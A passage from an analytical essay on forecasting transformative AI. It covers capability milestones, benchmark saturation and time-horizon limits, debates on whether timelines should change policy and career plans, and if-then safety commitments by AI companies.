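| Automated coder | All the coding at a leading AI company, so that the company no longer needs human programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run |
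| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, beating the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat a typical professional |

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts were about a year apart. In April he moved both dates earlier, and the gap stayed about the same. By November the group thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and its forecast for AI that matches top experts implied a median around the end of that year. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence follows the automation of coding within a year.

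Kokotajlo's April change shows how much a forecast of successive milestones depends on the assumed time between them. His evidence was mostly about coding and the pace of current progress, but it moved the later milestone's date by about as much as the earlier one's because he kept the gap between them nearly the same. That gap depends on how much AI will speed up research once it does most of the work. Forecasters have estimates of the speed-up so far, but they can't observe the later, larger one until AI has reached the earlier milestones.

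Forecasters who use a series of milestones also assume that AI will reach them in order. When Seth Baum and colleagues asked experts about several human-level tasks on the way to AGI, the experts disagreed about which would come first. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this problem by defining most of its milestones so that a system that reaches a later one can also do the work of the earlier ones. But AI might become excellent at choosing experiments while it still needs people to fix its code, in which case it would meet neither of the first two milestones.

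In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two milestones, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

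OpenAI chose the milestone, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced success in the month it had promised. The claim may well be true, but measurements by someone outside the company would be better evidence. The AI Futures Project's first two milestones have the same problem. Its forecasters don't work at the leading companies, so they would have to rely on company figures, or on outside estimates such as METR's, to learn whether an AI had replaced a company's programmers.

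OpenAI's date of March 2028 is also a target rather than a forecast. A company can put more people and computing power behind a target, and it can interpret the word "researcher" generously when the date comes. An outsider can turn the target into a forecast by estimating the probability that OpenAI will announce success by March 2028 and the probability that an independent evaluator will agree. The gap between the two estimates would show how much she trusts the company's measurements.

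### When the test runs out

Benchmarks avoid some of these disputes, because another organisation can set the problems and mark the answers. The research group Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best AI score at the time was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

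The two scores come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant only about 9% on the others. But anyone who had forecast when scores on the original set would reach, say, 90% would have had no clear way to check the forecast.

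A benchmark that went from nearly impossible to finished in 14 months is strong evidence of fast progress in mathematics. It is little help in predicting what happens next, because an AI that can barely solve the problems and one that could solve far harder ones would both score close to 100%. A forecaster needs a new test to tell them apart, and its scores won't continue the old curve.

METR's time horizons have no maximum score, but the tasks used to measure them impose a similar limit. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the AI fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, so the trend reached the end of its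 reliable range in the spring of 2026. Longer tasks would extend that range, but they are expensive to build because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

### How many rungs remain?

In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord made an objection that would apply even if forecasters never ran out of tests. AI keeps going from poor scores on a benchmark to nearly perfect ones, but nobody knows how many benchmarks are left. There might be one more layer of capability to master, or ten, so a forecaster who knew the exact pace still might not know which decade AI would finish in. If each layer took 14 months, as FrontierMath's top tier did, and AI mastered them one after another, one layer would take until late 2027 and ten would take nearly 12 years.

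Time horizons have the same problem, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. The table shows how long time horizons would take to grow from 16 hours to three possible thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months for recent progress.

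| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One working year | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 3.4 years | 6.0 years |

The choice of threshold makes a larger difference than the choice of trend. More measurements will show which doubling time is right, but not which threshold matters. Lifland chose the ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder (at an 80% success rate) by judgement. Someone who thinks AGI requires skills that don't depend on task length would reject all three thresholds.

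Ord argues that a milestone that looks like the last one may not be, because people tend to notice the next kind of work only when AI has mastered the one before it. His example is mathematics. Until the twentieth century, he says, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators then took over. Software later took over most of the algebra, and neither change ended the profession. If AI now takes over proofs, people will still have to decide which questions are interesting and invent new branches of the subject, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord thinks those abilities matter more and that AI hadn't yet shown them, though he accepts that it might soon.

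Ord also doubts that progress in mathematics and coding will carry over to everything else. Companies can train AI on millions of problems in those subjects because a computer can check whether each answer is right. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. AI could therefore pass every milestone in a series of mathematics and coding tests while remaining poor at work that nobody can check quickly. People who expect AI to automate its own research would reply that coding is the most important milestone, because a system that can improve AI could then fix its other weaknesses. Ord replies that research also needs original ideas, and that coding may not be what holds it back.

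Even superintelligence might not be the final milestone for someone who cares about effects on society. Ord compares a superintelligent system that has just left the data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate. Any employer would want to hire it, but few would make it chief executive of Apple, because it would lack experience of the company and relationships with the people in it. He estimates that it could need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait by pooling what they learned, but they couldn't gain experience of events that hadn't happened yet. On these figures, a forecaster who knew the exact date of superintelligence would still have almost two decades of uncertainty about when AI could fill some senior jobs.

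### What early answers can correct

Supporters of milestones can accept these objections and still point out that milestones resolve early. A forecaster who gives only a final date may wait until 2040 to learn that her method was bad, but she will know much sooner if she also forecasts five milestones for the next three years. Suppose she gives an 80% interval for each, and four of the five milestones fall outside their intervals. If her intervals were well calibrated and the milestones independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so she should probably widen all her ranges, including the one for transformative AI. Real milestones aren't independent, since one new training method could bring several forward together, so four misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they would be if the milestones were independent.

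In the 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, experts rated how to validate forecasts, using past data or near-term progress, as the most important question, at 4.62 out of 5. They gave the lowest feasibility score, 2.13, to the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be.

Forecasting near milestones also requires less of forecasters. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued in their 2019 survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an expert on narrow systems may be able to forecast the technologies needed for a more extreme change. The expert doesn't have to imagine self-improving AI or a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

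For example, in the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him. They had a clear measure, thirty years of data and a known target. Forecasters of transformative AI have good measures for some skills, but they don't know what scores would mean that AI had become transformative. And no one could tell from the accurate chess forecast when human-level AI would arrive.

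Forecasters can still use milestones to revise a final date, and can commit in advance to how they will do so. In the invented example with a single route, the median is 7 years at the start. It falls to 3 if milestone A takes one year, and rises to 8 if A is still unfinished after two. A forecaster who publishes those figures in advance can't later explain away slow progress on A, and her critics can see how much she thinks A matters. She can do the same with a real series of milestones by stating the final date she would give if AI reached the next one early, on time or late.

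A forecaster who uses milestones still has to estimate how long it will take to get from the last milestone she can test to the change she cares about. Her estimate should be a wide range, because the milestones AI has reached so far can't show how long that will be.

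## Which plans need a date, and which can wait for a milestone?

A better forecast of transformative AI helps a planner only if it could change what she does. Some people who work on AI policy think it rarely would, because most of the necessary work is the same whichever forecast is right.

### The case for ignoring the date

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that the right actions are mostly the same across the range of timelines he considered reasonable. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is 1 year away than if it is 100 years away. Within his range, he thought companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously, rival developers should coordinate on safety, and governments should hire competent people and start regulating in earnest, all as quickly as possible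 whatever the date.

Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images, but he says this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system to find its risks, some of which he thinks nobody could have anticipated, and win over people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident timeline would have helped a lot.

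Brundage called this the most hand-wavy of his reasons, and it is fairly weak evidence. An accurate forecast makes little difference if people ignore it, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had acted on it. Two years is also too short for many kinds of preparation, so a forecast that far ahead may have come too late to help.

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, so it was time to work on solutions. If every small change in the forecasts upsets a plan, she added, the plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something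 worse.

Michael Dickens agreed in a comment on her post. He argued that however much forecasting people do, there will always be a good chance the forecast is wrong, so they need a plan that works anyway. He thought slowing AI down would work in more possible futures than any other plan.

These arguments suggest that some plans remain worthwhile even if the date is wrong, but people may still disagree about which plans to choose. One commenter on Brundage's post rejected much of his list for reasons unrelated to timing. The commenter thought that researchers were hopelessly far from knowing how to align AGI and that most efforts to place well-intentioned people at AI companies had probably done harm. Another pointed out that persuading talented people to work on alignment takes them away from other work, and that this loss matters more if AGI is far off.

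### What Brundage changed his mind about

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to warn people about AI more effectively from outside the industry, where they would be less likely to dismiss his warnings as hype. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he recalled telling effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He later changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they believe a situation is urgent, and that if it is, somebody has to show them credibly why.

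His new argument, which is about persuasion, is compatible with his earlier claim that many of the right policies don't depend on the exact date. A minister may need a forecast to convince her to act at all, even if it doesn't affect what she then does. Brundage also warned that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy still moved slowly.

The same essay contains a second reason to care about timing, though Brundage doesn't present it as one. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most. He thought this left little time to set up new institutions, so he was particularly interested in what governments could do under existing laws. Someone who expected those systems in 20 years could sensibly have focused on new institutions instead.

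### Decisions that turn on the date

Under Elmore's post, a commenter with the username tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but listed several decisions that better forecasts would improve:

- Political strategy depends on whether the current US administration, or people it governs, will make the most important decisions about AI.
- Public communication is more valuable if the people who make those decisions will still remember what they heard in 2025.
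- Graduate school is a worse choice if the decisions will come before the student finishes.
- Philanthropists have several reasons to save their money for later, but these are much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away.
- Technical safety research on today's models is worth more if the first transformative systems resemble them.

tlevin was asking when people will make the important decisions, which could be well before transformative AI arrives. A government might have to decide in 2028 whether to allow a training run that produces such a system in 2030. A forecaster who gives only the arrival date leaves the planner to work out that earlier deadline for herself.

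The commenter OscarD gave the example of someone who wants to influence American politics and may have to choose which party to specialise in. A forecast can be used to estimate how likely AI is to arrive under each party. A Republican holds the presidency until January 2029, and OscarD gave the Democrats about an even chance of holding it after that. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, so the chance that it arrives under a Republican president is 64% (28% plus half of the other 72%). Ord's distribution gives about 10% to the same period, which makes the chance 55%. Someone with much better Democratic contacts could reasonably ignore a Republican advantage that small. But the AI Futures Project's forecast from November, 35% to 65% before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, gives a Republican figure of at least 68%, which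 is harder to ignore.

Technical researchers have a similar problem. One commented on Brundage's post that if the deadline were 5 years away, he would scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With 10 years, he would look for new ideas that others could scale up later, and with 20, he would spend more time training people and clarifying the problem. He thought perhaps a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines useful in this way. He cared more about the ratio between two timelines than the number of years between them, so the difference between 5 and 10 years mattered much more to him than the difference between 20 and 25.

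David Manheim, another commenter on Elmore's post, reached a different conclusion about policy. He wrote that a country facing 90% unemployment or a risk of extinction needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. Both may be right, because whether two years matter depends on how long the work takes. A researcher can choose between a five-year project and a seven-year one, but a government that needs to act at once doesn't have that choice.

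Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, but she thought many people reasoned badly about it. Some who came to PauseAI for advice had ruled out a PhD because it would take too long, as if a student could achieve nothing before graduating. Elmore had spent part of her own PhD organising other students at Harvard.

### What a project loses if AI arrives first

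If a project has to finish before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is its value on completion multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. According to a comment under Brundage's post, a technology that will take 30 years to have its effect loses more than half of its importance if the median estimate for AGI is 20 years away.

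Suppose a planner has to choose between a project worth 10 units after two years and another worth 25 units after six. If she ignores the chance that AI arrives within two years, the short project is worth 10. The long project has a higher expected value as long as the chance that AI arrives before year 6 is below 60%, because 25 × 40% is 10.

| Chance of arrival by year 2 | Chance of arrival by year 6 | Short project | Long project |
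|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 0% | 30% | 10 | 17.5 |
| 0% | 65% | 10 | 8.75 |
| 40% | 65% | 6 | 8.75 |

If a new study raises her probability for year 6 from 20% to 30%, she should still choose the long project. This illustrates Brundage's point, which holds even for quite large disagreements. Forecasters A and B, whose forecasts have the same median but different spreads, should both choose the long project. A would value the short project at 8.8 and the long one at 14.9, while B would value them at 10 and 19.1.

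The last row shows why an earlier date doesn't always favour quicker work. AI that arrives within two years ruins both projects, so the planner can ignore that possibility when comparing them. The choice depends on the chance that AI arrives between years 2 and 6 if it hasn't arrived by year 2. In the third row this chance is 65%, which makes the short project better. In the last row it is about 42%, so the long project is better even though AI will probably arrive sooner. A planner who knows only the chance of arrival by year 6 can't tell these cases apart.

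Choosing the wrong project near the threshold also loses her little, only 1.25 units in the third row. She would gain much from forecasting research only if it could change her estimate substantially. Suppose she gives a 50% chance of arrival by year 6 but could learn that the right figure is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. She would then choose the long project at 20% and the short one at 80%, and her expected value would rise from 12.5 to 15. If she could learn only that the figure is 45% or 55%, she would choose the long project either way and gain nothing.

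She may do better to study how much the projects are worth than when AI will arrive. If the long project is worth 12.5 units, the threshold falls from 60% to 20%, and if it is worth 50, it rises to 80%. Few people can estimate the value of a book or a new organisation to within a factor of two. Benjamin Todd, who also commented on Elmore's post, thought people could gain about ten times as much leverage by building up their skills, organisations or movements. If he is right, and the quick alternative would certainly produce results in time, the long investment is better unless AI has more than a 90% chance of arriving first.

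The rule undervalues projects that do some good before they finish. Elmore complained that people count only work they can complete before their median date, even though a project's impact builds up over its whole life. Suppose the long project delivers 5 units at the end of each year from year 2 to year 6, and the 65% chance of arrival is spread evenly over the last four years. Its expected value is then about 16.9 units rather than 8.75, which easily beats the short project. A protest group that attracts attention every year fits this example better than a book, which has no effect until publication.

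### Spending that pays off only if AI comes soon

Small changes in the forecast can matter for spending that is worth more when AI is likely to arrive early. A commenter on Brundage's post, whom another reader calls Carl, pointed out that if the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, a funder can justify spending twice as much to be ready for it. When Brundage asked for examples, Carl suggested funding a preferred AI company, buying AI chips and spending on American politics, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. He added that philanthropists compare expensive protection against pandemics with what the same money could do for AI, so an AI forecast can also determine whether they fund that protection.

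A hypothetical programme costs $100 million and would do $400 million worth of good if AGI arrives within ten years, but none otherwise. If the probability of AGI by then is 20%, the programme's expected benefit is $80 million, so the funder should refuse. At 30%, it is $120 million, so she should fund it. The same ten-point change did not affect the choice between the short and long projects.

Brundage conceded that the case for funding an AI company could depend more on timelines than his policy examples did, and said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. He still thought such funding could make sense if AGI were further away, because a well-funded company might also shape norms and public attitudes. If the funding turned out to be a mistake, he expected the reason to be something other than timing, such as more intense competition between developers.

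### Hedging between early and late arrival

No single project suits every possible date, so Ord recommends a portfolio of projects. He compares the problem to living near a volcano that could erupt next year or in ten years. The town's mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, but she should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which will be very useful if she has time to finish them. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. He worries that people who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake and bet on early arrival instead of just hedging against it.

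Ord wants someone to prepare for each period in which transformative AI could plausibly arrive, but no one has to prepare for all of them. An official with influence today can concentrate on the next two years while someone else founds a research field. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

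The commenter on Ord's essay who gave full automation of AI research an even chance within five years thinks most people should still focus on the early arrival of transformative AI. The commenter argues that this work has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, the near future is easier to plan for, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. Such work also remains fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is often of little use if AI comes early.

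Ord and the commenter could agree completely about leverage and still recommend different work, because the choice also depends on how likely AI is to come early. Let a year of well-aimed work do *m* times as much good if AI comes early as if it comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, work on the early case is better only if 0.2*m* is greater than 0.8, so *m* has to exceed 4. With a 50% chance, *m* only has to exceed 1. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, though he and the commenter are forecasting slightly different events.

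The commenter's point about transfer matters too. Suppose work aimed at early arrival keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival keeps only 20% if AI comes early. At a 20% chance of early arrival, *m* then has to exceed only 2. Nobody has measured any of these figures. The calculation also applies to the next person to join, since each newcomer adds less as more people work on the early case. That favours a mix of both kinds of work, though the mix could lean heavily towards early arrival.

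Another commenter disputed Ord's belief that people who work on AI are already hedging well. Many of them study problems other than alignment, and this commenter had seen almost no research reports explaining how to solve those problems if AI came soon. If the commenter is right, a portfolio can look balanced because some people talk constantly about AI arriving early, while much of the work depends on having plenty of time.

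### Triggers instead of dates

A planner can also avoid choosing a date by deciding in advance what observation will trigger the plan. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a version of this for AI developers. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if those protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must be able to stop users from using it that way. Developers can make the same commitment whether they expect such a model next year or in 2050.

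Several AI companies have written policies of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development as well.

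The thresholds were tested in practice in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. About seven months later, in September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

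OpenAI didn't need a forecast of the Critical date to restrict access in this way, because it controls its own model and can change who uses it within days. The example is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would keep a more demanding commitment. Its training pauses in August and September don't show whether it would, because no threshold triggered them.

Anthropic's policy failed in a different way. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge is easy to keep while the dangerous capability is far away. As the capability gets closer, the pledge becomes harder to keep and more tempting to rewrite. Anthropic still paused some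 training later that year, so a company may stop without a pledge, but outsiders can't base a plan on that possibility.

A trigger also depends on somebody noticing the capability. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that tests often can't accurately predict how an AI system will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that adding more autonomous systems makes the results less reliable. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

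If a test detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time, a plan that relies on it fails 30% of the time, however quickly people respond. A second, independent test of the same quality would cut that to 9%. Real tests share many blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. A developer can compensate by setting a low threshold, as OpenAI did when it treated a model as High capability before it was sure the model qualified, but the developer will then respond to some false alarms.

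### When the response is too slow

A trigger works only if people can notice it and respond before the next dangerous step. The table uses the seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical models as the time available to respond. The lead times are invented but not unusual, and each response starts on the day a model reaches High.

| Response | Lead time | Ready relative to the Critical model |
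|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the model | 2 weeks | More than 6 months early |
| Design new tests and hire people to run them | 4 months | 3 months early |
| Pass a national law | 3 years | 2 years and 5 months late |
| Agree a treaty with inspections | 6 years | 5 years and 5 months late |

A government that wants the law in place by the time the trigger comes has to start about two and a half years earlier. It therefore has to forecast when the trigger will come, which triggers were supposed to make unnecessary.

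A planner can use a forecast that gives probabilities instead of a precise date. Suppose the government needs three years to bring its law into effect and accepts a 10% risk that transformative AI arrives first. B gives a 10% chance of arrival within 4.8 years, so on his forecast the government can wait 1.8 years before it starts. A gives a 10% chance of arrival within 1.7 years, so on her forecast it should have started 1.3 years ago.

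Progress on AI evaluation laws has been slow by this standard. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that proposals for testing and monitoring AI go back most of a decade. In September 2026, the month of OpenAI's first Critical model, California's governor signed one law on standards for organisations that check AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading companies. The federal FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in those companies. It was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

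Governments have good reasons to be slow. Brundage cites David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. People who intervene early don't yet know enough about a technology to do it well, but once they know enough, the technology is harder to change. With a trigger, the government decides early and acts only once it has the evidence. This appears to solve the dilemma, but the seven months in the table would give a legislature very little time between getting the evidence and needing the law.

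Collingridge's own answer, as Brundage describes it, was to proceed in steps and prefer reversible policies. A legislature could combine this with a trigger by passing a law now that takes effect only when a model crosses a defined threshold, and repealing it if the danger never appears. The three years of debate would then happen before the trigger, and the response afterwards might take weeks. Legislators would have to define the threshold before anyone had seen the system it was meant to cover, so they would also need a quick way to correct it.

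In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something similar for AI that does AI research. The government would specify thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues say this strategy will be impossible without preparation now, although they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks.

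They therefore recommend preparations that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely. These include giving the government more information about what AI companies are doing, and developing technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify that both are keeping an agreement. Forecasters who disagree about dates can often agree on such measures. If preparation costs a twentieth of what it would save, preparing is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the danger has more than a 5% chance of arriving in the relevant period. Ord and Kokotajlo both put the chance of transformative AI arriving during the current presidential term above 5%.

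### Whether to save a campaign for the right moment

Campaigners also disagree about whether to wait for a trigger. In a comment on Elmore's post, David Kristoffersson raised an argument, which he attributed to Carl Shulman, that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most, when AI is improving extremely fast. On this view, a campaign should save its political influence for that moment.

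Elmore replied that trying to time a pause like this was "too galaxy-brained". She thought an accident would help the campaign mainly if people had already heard of a pause and understood that it could prevent such accidents. Will Aldred cited Evan Hubinger's argument that influence grows with use, since American presidents who win votes in Congress tend to win later ones more easily. Another commenter, GideonF, thought governments were very unlikely to agree to a pause until the public cared much more about AI, and that campaigning now mostly prepared for that time.

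The date matters a great deal if Shulman is right about political influence, because a campaign that spends its influence in 2026 will have less in 2030. Elmore's argument implies that the campaign should start at once whatever the forecast, but it also includes a judgement about timing. She thinks making the public familiar with an idea takes longer than the time between a serious accident and the decision that follows. Campaigners could check that lead time against earlier accidents in other industries without knowing when AGI will arrive.
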